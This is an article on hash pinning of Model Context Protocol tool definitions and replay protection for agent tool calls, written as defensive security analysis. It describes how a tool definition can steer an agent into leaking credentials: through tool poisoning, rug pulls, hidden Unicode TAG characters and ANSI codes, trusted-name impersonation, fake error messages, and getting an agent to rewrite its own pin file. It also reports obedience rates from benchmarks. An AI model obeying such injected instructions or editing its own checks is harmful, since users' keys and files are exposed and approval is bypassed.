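# Hash pinning of tool definitions and nonce-based replay protection for LLM tool calls

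## How agents obtain and call tools, and what can change or be repeated

Hash pinning and nonce-based replay protection are two security checks for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools such as a file search, a mail account or a payment service. An agent gets its information about a tool from the tool definition, a short text supplied by whoever runs the tool. With hash pinning, the agent's software stores a fingerprint of the definition that the user approved and compares it with the fingerprint of any version that arrives later to detect changes. A nonce is a value that a receiver accepts only once. If every tool call carries one, the receiver can recognise and refuse a call that it has already processed.

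Both checks are older than language models. Package managers compare digests of the software they download, and network protocols have used nonces for decades. Agents add a new complication because the model may act on any sentence in a tool's description, so one new line can change what it does next even if the tool's code stays the same.

Much of the work on these checks for agents concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agents use to list and call tools. In MCP, the client is the program on the agent's side, and the server publishes and runs the tools.

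### One session, in order

To start a session, the client either launches a server program on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (stdio), or sends HTTP requests to a remote server. In older revisions of the standard, a handshake came next. Since July 2026, each request has instead included its protocol version and the client's capabilities.

The client then sends a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with its tool definitions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the chapter of the specification that governs this exchange, a definition can hold a name, a display title, a description, icons, a schema for the input, a schema for the output, and annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour. A small invented one looks like this:

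```json
{
  "name": "list_files",
  "description": "List the files in a project folder.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "folder": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Folder to list, relative to the project root",
        "default": "."
      }
    }
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The text that can steer the model is in the tool's name, its description, the description of the `folder` parameter, and the default value. Rashidi (2026) points out in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that strings inside the schema affect the model just as the main description does. Once these strings are in the context (the text the model reads when producing its next output), nothing separates them from the agent's standing instructions. The annotation is mainly for the client, which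 may use `readOnlyHint` to decide whether to ask the user before a call. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

In the mainstream clients that Rashidi describes, the user next approves the server with one click in a dialog that shows the tool names and sometimes the descriptions. From then on, the client puts the definitions into the model's context on every turn. The specification recommends more than this. A person should always be able to deny a tool call, and the application should show which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation. But these are SHOULD rules, which in internet standards allow exceptions for good reason, while MUST rules are binding. A client that never asks for confirmation can therefore still claim to conform.

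The model reads the tool definitions in its context, picks a tool and writes the arguments. The client sends the call to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs the tool and returns a result, often plain text, with a flag for failures. The client passes that text to the model, including any error messages, so that the model can correct itself and try again. A server can therefore add text to the model's context through results as well as definitions, but the approval dialog covers only the definition.

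### A changed description and a repeated payment

Suppose the user approved `list_files` on Monday. On Thursday the server returns a definition with the same name and schema but one more sentence in its description. The new sentence is an instruction to read a credentials file first and include its contents in the `folder` argument. If the model follows it, the credentials go to the server with the rest of the call. The tool can still list files correctly, so a user who checks only the results would not notice the change.

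Security researchers call instructions to the model in a tool definition *tool poisoning*, and a change that makes a tool malicious after the user has approved it a *rug pull*. Thursday's definition is an example of both. A server can also poison a definition from the start, in which case the fingerprint taken at approval is of the poisoned text and every later comparison will match. Coding agents are an attractive target because, as Rashidi notes, their working context routinely holds unpublished source code, cloud credentials and SSH keys. An attacker only has to put a request in the definition and give a plausible reason for it.

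A replay leaves every definition intact. An agent pays a bill with this request, shortened to its main fields:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice": "INV-204", "amount_eur": 500 }
  }
}
```

An attacker obtains a copy of the message and sends it to the server again a minute later. The tool exists, the arguments are well formed, and the client did send this message once, so a server that checks only those things pays another 500 euros. The attacker does not have to alter or understand the message, but does need any credential the server requires, such as an access token, either in the copy or from another source.

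### What hashes, signatures and nonces prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same bytes always give the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that share one. If *d₀* is the approved definition and *d₁* is the one the server returns today, the client compares *H(d₀)* with *H(d₁)*. A match shows, for practical purposes, that the bytes are the same. It does not show who wrote them or whether *d₀* was harmless, and it covers nothing outside them, such as the code that runs when the model calls the tool or the image at an icon's web address. A mismatch can be trivial, because reordering the fields of the JSON changes the digest. Canonicalization prevents this by writing equivalent JSON in one fixed byte form before hashing. The client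 also has to keep the old digest itself, because if the digest is sent with the definition, anyone who changes the text can compute a new digest to match.

A message authentication code adds a secret key that the sender and receiver share. In HMAC, the common construction, the sender uses the key *k* to compute *HMAC(k, m)* and attaches it to the message *m*. The receiver recomputes the value, and a match shows that a holder of *k* produced the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not which holder produced it. A digital signature identifies the keyholder, because only one party has the private key that makes the signature, while anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature does not rule out a dishonest keyholder or a stolen key, and the person checking it must have obtained the public key from a reliable source.

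Neither an HMAC nor a signature shows that a message is new. A copied payment message still has a correct HMAC when it arrives a second time, because it is the same message. To prevent such replays, the sender puts a fresh random nonce in each message and computes the HMAC or signature over the whole message, including the nonce, so that an attacker can't substitute another nonce. The receiver verifies the HMAC or signature and checks whether it has already accepted that nonce. If it has, it rejects the message; otherwise, it records the nonce and acts on the message. The lookup and recording must be one indivisible step, or two copies that arrive at the same instant can both pass.

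With nonces alone, the receiver would have to store every nonce for as long as the key is in use. Protocols therefore tend to add a timestamp *t* and a validity window *W*. In the simplest version, the receiver accepts a message only while *t* ≤ now ≤ *t* + *W* and can delete the nonce afterwards. At 100 calls a second with a five-minute window, it stores about 30,000 nonces at a time. The timestamp also lets the receiver reject a message that an attacker intercepts on Monday and first delivers on Tuesday, which would pass a nonce check because its nonce is unused. A timestamp without a nonce would let an attacker repeat a message until the window closes, and timestamps only work if the clocks on both sides roughly agree.

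TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, protects messages only while they travel over a connection. It prevents outsiders from reading or altering them, and the server's certificate shows that it controls its domain name. A malicious server can have a valid certificate for its own domain. Clients, gateways and servers decrypt the messages and often write them to logs, and someone who copies a call from a log can send it again over a new TLS connection.

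### Four attacker positions

Which of these checks helps depends on where the attacker stands. Four positions are worth keeping apart:

1. A malicious server operator writes the definitions, runs the code and composes the results. Rashidi grants this attacker nothing else: no code execution on the user's machine, no place on the network, no way to modify the client. Real software is sometimes less strict. Through the flaw registered as CVE-2025-6514, which Rashidi lists, a malicious server could get the client program mcp-remote to run operating-system commands. Nonces are beside the point against a malicious operator, who receives every call anyway and can execute a payment twice without resending anything.
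2. An attacker with a compromised package or maintainer account publishes a malicious version of an honest author's server under the author's name. If users run that server locally, the attacker's code typically runs with their own permissions and does not need the model's help to read their files.
3. An attacker on the network or with access to logs reads messages and sends copies, while the server and its operator stay honest. Where TLS is missing, this attacker can rewrite definitions in transit as well.
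4. The author of text that the model reads has no keys and no access to client or server. This person writes a web page, an email or a code comment, waits for a tool to return it, and relies on the model to follow the instructions inside (prompt injection). The client then sends a brand-new call with a fresh nonce and a valid signature, to a tool whose definition has not changed. Both checks pass.

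Several parts of MCP let more people occupy the network-and-logs position. The specification recommends that clients log tool usage for audits. Servers can have chosen arguments copied into HTTP headers for load balancers and proxies to use, and the specification warns server developers not to do this with passwords or API keys, because every intermediary can see the headers. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) allows a shared gateway to store a tool list that the server has marked public and serve it to any user, so whoever controls the gateway controls the definitions its users receive.

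### What the specification requires

The current specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time and to differ between users with different permissions. The set must not vary from one connection to the next or as a side effect of other requests on the same connection, but a dishonest server can ignore this rule. Tool definitions have no field for a digest, version number or signature.

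When its tool list changes, a server that has declared the `listChanged` capability SHOULD send a `notifications/tools/list_changed` message to subscribed clients. The message signals only that the client's stored list is out of date, without naming the changed tools or including the old or new text, and the client fetches the list again. Servers also attach a lifetime to each list (five minutes in the specification's example), but this is only a hint, since the definitions may change before it runs out. Neither the tools chapter nor the caching chapter requires the client to ask the user for consent again. Rashidi, who worked with the older handshake, describes the notification as cache invalidation rather than renewed consent, and that description still fits. A malicious server can omit the notification and wait for the client's next `tools/list` request.

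Not all clients react to the notification. In *MCP*, a feature request on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reports that its command-line version ignores the message and keeps the old tool list until the session restarts. If a server rejects a call because certain headers are missing or do not match the body, the client SHOULD fetch the tool list, look for changes to the input schema and retry, according to the specification (Model Context Protocol, *Streamable HTTP*, 2026). That sequence contains no approval step either.

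Every request has an `id`, but it does not work as a nonce for detecting repeated calls. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids only an ID that matches another of the sender's requests still waiting for a response, so the sender can reuse an ID once its request has been answered. The June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) was stricter and forbade a sender from reusing any ID within a session. Both rules rely on the sender to comply, which an attacker resending stolen messages would not do.

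Legitimate retries can also repeat a tool's effects. If the response stream breaks, the client loses the answer, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires it to issue the request again under a new ID. If the request was for a payment, the server may already have made it, and the new ID doesn't show that the second request is a retry. A tool can carry an `idempotentHint`, which Docs.rs' *ToolAnnotations*, the documentation of a Rust library, describes as a promise that repeating a call with the same arguments has the same effect. The hint is false by default, as Model Context Protocol (2026) notes in a March blog post, and like every annotation it is only a hint. May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency, as quoted in TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, says that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

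In the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) explicitly addresses replay of one string, `requestState`. A server that needs more information mid-call can return this string, and the client must send it back unchanged with its retry. The server must treat the string it gets back as attacker-controlled, and must protect it with an HMAC or similar if it affects authorization, access to resources or business logic. To guard against replay, the server SHOULD include the authenticated user, a short expiry time and an identifier of the original request in the protected part. The chapter warns that these measures do not guarantee single use, and that a server that needs it MUST enforce it itself.

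The standard format of an ordinary `tools/call` includes no nonce, timestamp or signature. A server operator who wants each call to be accepted only once also needs a record of past calls, and the protocol's July 2026 revision makes it easier to run a server without one. According to the announcement, any request can go to any instance of a server, with no storage shared between instances (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An instance without access to another instance's records will accept a payment call that the other has already processed.

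## Client-side hash pins on tool definitions

An MCP tool definition has no field for a digest, so software on the agent's side has to compute and store one. Three programs do this in different ways. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source library that developers build into their own agents, with a component that fingerprints tool definitions. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes the toolkit as a public preview that may still change. The security company Invariant Labs released mcp-scan, a command that users run periodically. The third, mcpseal, is a small open-source proxy that sits between the client and the server and checks the definitions before passing them on.

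### From a definition to a stored digest

The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Select the fields to protect, such as the name, description and input schema.
2. Write them in canonical form.
3. Compute the SHA-256 digest of those bytes.
4. Store the digest under the names of the server and the tool, since two servers may both offer a `search` tool.
5. When the server sends the definition again, repeat steps 1 to 3 and compare the result with the stored digest.
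6. Pass the definition on if the digests match. If they differ, block the tool or ask the user.

Take the `list_files` tool again. With the keys in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, its three main fields become this string:

```
{"description":"List the files in a project folder.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"folder":{"default":".","description":"Folder to list, relative to the project root","type":"string"}},"type":"object"},"name":"list_files"}
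```

Call its digest *h1*. A week later the server sends a definition with a different description for the `folder` parameter:

```
{"description":"List the files in a project folder.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"folder":{"default":".","description":"Folder to list, as an absolute path","type":"string"}},"type":"object"},"name":"list_files"}
```

The new digest, *h2*, has no visible relation to *h1*, and this would be true even if the server had changed only a comma, so the client can detect only that something changed. To show the user what changed, it also needs the old text, which can't be recovered from the digest. mcpseal displays the old and new descriptions when it blocks a tool. Microsoft's component stores one digest for the main description and another for the schema, so in this case its alert would name the schema but not the parameter.

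The new wording could be an honest improvement or an attempt to make the model name folders outside the project. The digests differ either way, so someone has to decide which it is. The monitoring library documented in Waxell's *Rug Pull Detection for MCP Tools* lets the developer supply a function that receives both hashes and a text comparison and returns the decision.

### One byte form for equivalent JSON

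Suppose a server written in Python offers an image tool whose `scale` parameter has the default value `1.0`. A Python client that reads the definition and writes it out again produces `1.0`. A Node.js client produces `1`, because JavaScript drops the trailing zero. The two clients therefore compute different digests for the same definition.

This matters when several people share their pins. mcpseal has Python and Node.js versions, and its users commit their hashes to the project's repository. If each version used its language's standard JSON writer, a pin made in one could fail in the other. By default, Python's writer puts a space after each comma and colon and turns *é* into an escape sequence, while the Node.js writer does neither.

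The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785, 2020) fixes these choices. It writes numbers as JavaScript does, so `1.0` becomes `1`. It also removes whitespace outside strings, sorts every object's fields by one rule, prescribes how to escape characters, and encodes the result as UTF-8.

The scheme also forbids duplicate field names within a JSON object. Many parsers keep the last duplicate, but some keep the first. If a server sends two `description` fields, the program that checks the pin might hash the harmless one while the client gives the other to the model.

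RFC 8785 preserves array order and string contents. Reordering a schema's list of required parameters therefore changes the digest, even though the tool accepts the same inputs. This causes a needless alert, but cleaning up strings before hashing would be dangerous. If a program removed invisible characters, for instance, a clean description and one with hidden instructions could have the same digest.

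Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), the draft specification for this part of the toolkit, requires a SHA-256 hash of the "canonical schema". Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.3.0*, the toolkit's Rust library, passes the schema to serde_json, a general-purpose JSON library, and hashes the output. serde_json sorts object fields by default, so reordered fields cause no alert. But any other package in the same program can turn on an option that preserves the original order, and the option then applies to every package. serde_json also leaves `1.0` unchanged, so its digest for the image tool's schema would differ from one that follows RFC 8785.

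### Which fields the hash covers

A pin detects changes only in the hashed fields. mcpseal hashes the name, description and input schema. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes mcp-scan as detecting changes to tool descriptions, but doesn't name the hash function or list all the hashed fields.

Other programs check different data. *mcp-context-protector*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a proxy that also checks the server's instructions, a separate text that tells the model how to use the server. The proxy ignores the order of tools and parameters when it compares versions. *Tool Definition Pinning* describes an adapter between clients and servers that counts added and removed tools as changes. ai-tool-guard's *MCP Drift Detection* describes a JavaScript library that hashes a tool's name and schema but not its main description. cc-audit's *pinning.rs* hashes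 the client's configuration for each server, which is mostly the command that starts the server.

| Program | Main description | Input schema | Server instructions | Response to a new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Rust library | yes | yes | no | no change alert |
| Invariant Labs, mcp-scan | yes | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| mcpseal | yes | yes | no | not stated |
| Trail of Bits, proxy | yes | yes | yes | blocks the tool |
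| *Tool Definition Pinning* | yes | yes | not stated | warns or blocks, if enabled |
| ai-tool-guard | no | yes | no | reports it as unpinned |
| cc-audit | no | no | no | none, but reports a new server |

If a hash covers only the main description, the server can change parameter descriptions and default values without changing the hash, so the altered `folder` text above would pass. ai-tool-guard hashes the schema but not the main description, so a server can add an instruction there undetected. Its documentation mostly addresses agents that send malformed arguments because a schema changed, and the schema is the right thing to hash for that reliability problem.

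cc-audit presents its check as "MCP tool pinning for rug-pull attack detection", but a server can change every definition it serves without affecting the hash. One command in its tests starts a package without naming a version. The same command, with the same hash, can start a newer release next month. The check does catch a configuration that someone has edited to start a different package, even if that package copies the old definitions word for word.

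None of the field lists in the table includes titles, annotations or output schemas. Each omission leaves an opening:

- A client may display the title when it asks the user to confirm a call, so a changed title can misdescribe the action.
- A client may skip the confirmation for tools marked `readOnlyHint`. If a server changes that annotation from false to true on a tool that deletes files, the client stops asking and the pin still matches. The specification's rule about untrusted servers may not help, since this user has already approved the server.
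- An output schema has descriptions of its own, which reach the model in any client that includes the schema in the context.

Hashing the whole definition except for a list of excluded fields would be safer than hashing only a list of included ones. It would also cover fields that later versions of MCP add. However, it would cause more alerts, for instance when a server moves an icon to a new address.

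New tools are a larger gap because the attacker doesn't have to touch anything the user approved. In Microsoft's Rust library, the function `check_rug_pull` returns no alert for a tool without a stored fingerprint. A server can leave `list_files` as it was and add a second tool whose description tells the model to read a credentials file. The model reads that description with all the others, so the instruction can work even if the model never calls the new tool. Trail of Bits calls this line jumping. Renaming an old tool also avoids the alert, since the library looks up fingerprints by server and tool name. The library warns about duplicate and similar names, but only between different servers. It still searches the new tool for suspicious phrases and hidden characters, but an attacker can avoid the patterns it looks for.

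The toolkit's Python package handles new tools better. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a tutorial with the same title as the draft, describes a command, also named mcp-scan, that saves fingerprints to a file and later reports changed, new and removed tools. In the tutorial, the command reads the definitions from a configuration file, so it detects changes on the server only if someone first copies the server's current definitions into that file.

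### What happens to the baseline after a mismatch

When a digest differs, Microsoft's draft requires a critical alert and requires the scanner to "update the stored fingerprint version". That phrase is ambiguous. If the scanner replaces the old digests with the new ones, the changed definition becomes the baseline and the alert fires only once, so a user who misses it gets no second warning. If the scanner only increments a version counter, the alert fires again at every check.

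The Rust library does neither. `check_rug_pull` compares the digests without changing anything, including the counter. A separate function, `register_tool`, stores the digests of whatever definition it receives. If the tool already has a fingerprint, `register_tool` overwrites the digests, adds one to the version and returns without an alert. The table shows one tool over a series of calls, where *h1* and *h2* are the digests of the original and the changed definition.

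| Call | Stored afterwards | Version | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the original | *h1* | 1 | none |
| Check the changed definition | *h1* | 1 | critical |
| Check the changed definition again | *h1* | 1 | critical |
| Register the changed definition | *h2* | 2 | none |
| Check the changed definition | *h2* | 2 | none |
| Check the original | *h2* | 2 | critical |

The alert repeats until the surrounding program calls `register_tool` on the changed definition. The pin works as intended if the program does this only after a person approves the change. If the program checks each new list and then registers it regardless, the alert fires once. If it registers first and checks afterwards, it compares the changed definition with itself and never raises the alert. Under the draft, operators should check whenever they register a tool again, but the library doesn't enforce this. After the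 overwrite, only the version number shows that the definition changed.

A restart can also lose the baseline, because the Rust scanner keeps its fingerprints only in memory. `register_tool` accepts definitions, not stored digests, so a program has to save the approved definitions itself and register them again before its first check. If it instead registers the definitions the server currently offers, any changes made since approval become part of the baseline.

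An alert does not block the tool either. The scanner only returns a list of findings. The draft's checks before a tool call cover lists of allowed and forbidden tools, approval for sensitive tools and a limit on the number of calls, but not the fingerprints. The developer has to write code to withhold a tool after an alert. The tutorial's sample program, for example, does not start if the scanner returns any critical finding.

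The draft's second component, the drift detector, compares snapshots of a server's whole tool list. It rates a removed tool or a changed parameter type as critical, and a changed description as "info", the lowest level. For an agent, the description is the text most likely to carry an attack, and a team that hides info-level messages will not see the change. The ranking makes more sense for conventional software, where rewording a description breaks nothing. The detector may not report the new `folder` text at all, because the comparisons the draft requires don't include parameter descriptions. The draft also defines a general alert for schema changes but assigns it no severity.

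### Trust on first use

Every pin needs a first definition to compare against. Accepting the first one seen as the baseline is called trust on first use, and the remote-login program SSH does this with server keys. If the first definition is already malicious, the client will keep accepting it, so it matters whether anyone reads the text before the client stores it.

*We built the security layer MCP always needed* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes a proxy that blocks a new server, including its tool descriptions, until the user approves it. The user opens a separate command-line program to read and approve the server's instructions and all tool and parameter descriptions. If a tool changes later, the proxy withholds that tool, but if the server's instructions change, it blocks the whole server because those instructions can affect how the model uses every tool.

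If Microsoft's drift detector has no baseline for a server, it stores the current tool list as the baseline without asking for confirmation and reports that nothing has changed. The draft lists this behaviour in a table of components that must "fail closed", or refuse when something goes wrong. But the detector accepts the list instead, so anyone who can delete the baseline can get a changed list accepted without an alert.

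The adapter in *Tool Definition Pinning* creates a new baseline for every session. If tool definitions change during a session, it can warn the client, reject the request, or keep only the unchanged tools. The client accepts a legitimate upgrade by starting a new session, but this would also accept a malicious change. An agent that reconnects automatically after an error would be blocked once and then pin the attacker's definition. The documentation states that trust does not carry over between sessions, so these pins help only against changes made during a session.

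### Scanning on demand or checking every definition

mcp-scan finds the servers in the client's configuration files, connects to each one and fetches its tool descriptions. It compares them with the hashes it already has and looks for malicious instructions, partly through an online service. For this it sends tool names and descriptions to Invariant Labs, which also collects data on how descriptions change over time.

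All of this happens only when someone runs the command. The developer pratikdhanave (2025), in *MCP-Scan*, runs it before each deployment and expects the next scan to reveal a changed description before the change can affect a production session. That holds only if the scan falls between the change and the session, and the operator of a remote server can change a definition one minute after the scan.

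The scanner also opens its own connection to the server, so a malicious server that recognises the scanner can send it the approved definition and send the changed one to the agent's client. The recommended command, `uvx mcp-scan@latest`, downloads the newest version of the scanner each time and so runs code that the user has not pinned.

Trail of Bits' main argument for its design is that a proxy sees the same definitions that the client is about to receive, and this applies to mcpseal too. mcpseal hashes a definition each time a server sends one, while the Trail of Bits proxy compares definitions when it connects and when the server announces a change. mcpseal's rule is safer against a malicious server, which can leave out the announcement. According to Invariant Labs' *mcp-scan*, the scanner also has a proxy mode that applies security rules to live traffic. It works only while the command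 is running and removes itself from the configuration afterwards.

### Computing, storage and maintenance

An ordinary processor computes SHA-256 at hundreds of megabytes a second, so hashing a hundred two-kilobyte definitions takes roughly a millisecond. The only published timing for any of these programs comes from one user, pratikdhanave, who reports that a full mcp-scan run takes about three seconds on their configuration, but that run does much more than hash.

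Hash pins also take little storage. Each entry in the fingerprint file of Microsoft's Python package holds two 64-character digests and the names of the server and tool. An entry takes about 250 bytes, so a hundred tools need about 25 kilobytes. A program that also keeps the old text needs additional space equal to the size of the definitions.

Pinning can increase network traffic. When it is on, the adapter in *Tool Definition Pinning* bypasses the cached tool list so that it always checks the server's current definitions, and each check requires another request to the server.

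The larger burden is the time people spend reviewing changes. Trail of Bits gives the example of a vendor that updates its MCP server every time the large service behind it changes. Users who have to approve each update may stop reading the changes or stop using the proxy. Trail of Bits recommends that organisations with frequently changing servers leave the review to security engineers.

The Trail of Bits proxy identifies a local server by the exact command that starts it. If that command changes at all, the proxy treats the server as new, and the user has to review it from the beginning even if its tool definitions are the same.

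DataStax's *MCP trust* shows how a software team can keep its pins in a file in the project's repository and run an automatic check that fails when a definition no longer matches its pin. If the change was intentional, the developer creates new pins and commits the file, and a colleague sees in code review which definitions changed. If nobody intended the change, the team investigates before trusting the tool again.

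### Who can rewrite the pins

Anyone who can write to the pin file can approve a tool definition. The Trail of Bits proxy keeps its approvals in a JSON file in the user's home directory and runs any configuration listed there without prompting the user. mcpseal keeps its pins in `.mcp-lock.json` inside the project, and its `approve` command updates them.

The operator of a malicious remote server normally can't reach either file, but a coding agent often can, because it edits files and runs commands with the user's permissions. A web page or a tool result could contain an instruction to run the `approve` command or edit the file, and if the agent follows it, the changed definition will match its pin. A malicious local server can usually edit the pin file itself, but it can also read the user's other files, so the pin was not much of an obstacle to it anyway.

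Keeping the file in a repository helps only if someone reviews changes before they take effect. A proxy that reads the developer's working copy will accept an edit at once, before anyone reviews it. Storing the pins under a different user account, or in a place the agent can read but not write, gives stronger protection. An administrator can also sign the file, provided the agent cannot access the private key. mcpseal offers something similar to organisations that use its paid service. The program can download a signed policy and verify the signature.

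Finally, an attacker may not need to touch the pins. mcpseal relies on the client's configuration, which its `install` command changes to start each server through the proxy. Anyone who can edit that configuration can restore the direct connection, and the definitions then bypass mcpseal. cc-audit would detect this change, since its hash covers those start commands. But cc-audit keeps its own pins in an ordinary file, and `cc-audit pin --update` accepts every change in the configuration at once.

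## A 2026 experiment with changed and concealed tool definitions

A pin made at approval detects only later changes to a tool definition, so its value depends on how many attacks make such changes. In July 2026, Rashidi tested eight attack techniques over a real MCP connection, only one of which changed a definition after the user had approved it.

Rashidi wrote a malicious server and a client that starts it as a local program, lists its tools, calls them and examines the exact bytes that come back. No language model takes part. The techniques are:

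1. A tool's description contains a plain instruction to read the user's SSH private key and leak it.
2. The description of a harmless unit converter tells the model to copy the attacker in on every email it sends with a different, trusted tool.
3. A description appears on screen as "Formats code neatly." but also contains an instruction to leak data, written in characters that the screen omits.
4. A parameter description asks the agent to paste in the whole conversation, including any API keys, supposedly to verify the session.
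5. The default value of a test runner's parameter switches off the sandbox, the barrier that limits what the agent's commands can do.
6. The server names its tools `read_file` and `list_dir`, like tools the agent already trusts.
7. A failed call returns a fake recovery instruction to download and run a script.
8. The tool `list_dir` has a harmless description at approval. In the next tool list, the description also tells the model to read a cloud credentials file and pass the contents to another tool.

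These cover five surfaces (places where a server can attack): the tool's description, input schema, name and error message, and its definition after approval.

For each technique, Rashidi recorded whether the payload arrives in the text that a typical client gives the model, whether it passes a keyword filter, whether it is missing from the approval view but present in the data, and whether the protocol requires the user to approve again after a change. The filter flags a text only if it contains both a commanding phrase, such as "you must", and a sensitive term, such as "api key".

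### Results

All eight payloads arrived in the text meant for the model. Rashidi calls this unsurprising, since the protocol exists to deliver such text. Four of the eight passed the filter, and one was invisible in the approval view. The protocol did not require a new approval for any of them.

| Technique | Passed the filter | Invisible in the approval view |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the description | no | no |
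| Instruction about another tool | no | no |
| Invisible characters | yes | yes |
| Request for credentials in a parameter | yes | no |
| Dangerous default value | yes | no |
| Name of a trusted tool | yes | no |
| False error message | no | no |
| Description changed after approval | no | no |

The credential request and the default value passed the filter because neither contains a phrase from its list of commands. The tool names work without an instruction, and the invisible characters do not match the ordinary letters the filter searches for.

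Rashidi also ran the filter on 25 harmless descriptions written for the test, and it flagged none. It could easily flag harmless descriptions of real tools, though. For example, it would flag "You must supply an access token" because the sentence contains a term from each list.

The approval view was also a simplified stand-in, a function that removes invisible characters and checks whether the payload remains. It was therefore bound to confirm Rashidi's prediction about the invisible characters. The function also counts a payload as visible if its characters can be displayed, even if no approval dialog would show them. The dialog can't contain the false error message, because the user approves the server before making any calls. The protocol doesn't require the client to display the changed description, and the credential request and the default value are visible only in a client that shows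 the whole input schema.

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven real clients and found that five did not check tool definitions for malicious content. In Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline, the dialog for approving a call includes every argument, but the user has to scroll sideways to read long ones. In the researchers' demonstration, stolen credentials were out of view unless the user scrolled.

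The figure of 0 of 8 for re-approval is based on a sample of one, because only one of the eight techniques changes an approved definition. The figure also describes what the specification requires, and a client may do more, as the Trail of Bits proxy does when it withholds a changed tool. According to Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, MCP does require a client to get the user's explicit consent before it runs a command that installs a local server. That rule does not cover the tool definitions that the server later sends.

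Rashidi repeated the experiment with three Python server libraries. All 32 outcomes, four observations for each of eight techniques, were the same in every library. Rashidi concludes that the gaps come from the protocol and not from one library's code. But two of the libraries belong to the same official software kit, and all three servers sent identical payloads. The client, which handles the filter, the approval view and any request for a new approval, also stayed the same throughout. The comparison does show that none of the three libraries altered or rejected the malicious text before sending it.

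### Characters that the display omits

To show a character, a program looks up its shape in a font. Some valid characters have no shape there, and many programs display nothing for them, not even an empty box. A model still receives these characters because its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, uses each character's Unicode number. Rashidi used an obsolete block of Unicode characters, originally meant for labelling languages, that has an invisible counterpart for every ordinary English letter. An attacker can therefore put a whole invisible sentence after a visible one.

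Johann Rehberger had already demonstrated this with a real client and model in the blog post *MCP: Untrusted Servers and Confused Clients*. Rehberger's tool returned a message of the day, and its description contained an invisible instruction to call a different tool first. The description looked harmless in Claude Desktop, but when the user asked for the message, Claude called the other tool first. Claude Desktop asked for permission before each call, so an attentive user could have refused.

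Terminal control codes, which set colours and move the cursor, can also hide ordinary letters. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) describes how a server can use them to print text in the background colour, overwrite it or clear the screen. Version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal, did not filter these codes, so users could miss text that the model received. Rashidi's analysis of fonts would not predict this concealment, because the hidden letters have normal shapes.

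Rashidi measured whether the altered tool definitions were delivered, not whether a model obeyed them. To check the credential request, the test program itself called the tool with a fake key and confirmed that the server had logged it. For evidence on whether models obey, Huang and colleagues cite MCPTox, an earlier benchmark of poisoned tool definitions. Of the 20 agents it tested, o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, had the highest attack success rate, at 72.8%.

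Results for invisible text vary much more. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) added invisible instructions to trivia questions and tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without hints or a tool for running code, the models followed the instructions at most 1.1% of the time. With the code tool and a hint that the characters held an instruction, Claude Opus 4 always followed instructions written in the kind of character Rashidi used, while GPT-5.2 almost never did. Coding agents can usually run code, but a user could notice the hint if an attacker put it in the visible part of a description.

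*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) describes a benign use for the same characters. A teacher uses them to hide an instruction in an assignment, asking for a particular phrase at the end of the answer, to catch students who paste the assignment into a chatbot. In tests up to the end of July 2026, seven of 13 model configurations produced the phrase at least once in 12 attempts, without any hint. The other six never did. Aiersilan and colleagues suggest that either something removed the characters before they reached the model, or the model received them and did not act on them.

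Neither study used tool definitions, but the possibility of removal affects how to interpret Rashidi's 8 of 8 result. Rashidi examined the text that arrived at the client, and a model provider can still strip the invisible characters before the text reaches the model.

### Which of the eight a pin would catch

Rashidi did not test hash pins, so the following is analysis rather than a result from the study. It assumes that the client stores a pin for each tool when the user approves the server, and that the pin covers the tool's name, description and input schema.

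Such a pin would catch one of the eight, the changed description of `list_dir`. Six others are already present at approval, so the client would pin the poisoned definitions. The false error message arrives in a call's result, which the pin doesn't cover.

The outcome changes if the server behaves well at first and introduces the same attack later:

| Technique | As in the experiment | If introduced after approval |
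|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the description | no alert | alert |
| Instruction about another tool | no alert | alert for the unit converter |
| Invisible characters | no alert | alert |
| Request for credentials in a parameter | no alert | alert |
| Dangerous default value | no alert | alert |
| Name of a trusted tool | no alert | alert only if the program reports new tools |
| False error message | no alert | no alert |
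| Description changed after approval | alert | the same case |

The one-in-eight result depends on when Rashidi's server introduced each attack, so it is not a general success rate for pins. An attacker who expects a pin has a reason to put the instruction in the first version if the user won't spot it there, and invisible characters make it easier to hide.

The unit converter attack is hard to investigate even when the pin works. The attacker changes how the model sends email without changing the email tool, so that tool's pin still matches. Someone who notices the extra recipient and checks only the email tool's definition will find nothing wrong.

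Catching the false error message requires checking tool results. The Trail of Bits proxy can pass every tool response to a separate program that looks for prompt injection. If that program raises an alert, the proxy holds the response until the user reviews it. This check depends on the program recognising the attack, whereas a hash comparison only has to detect a difference.

### The proposed remedies

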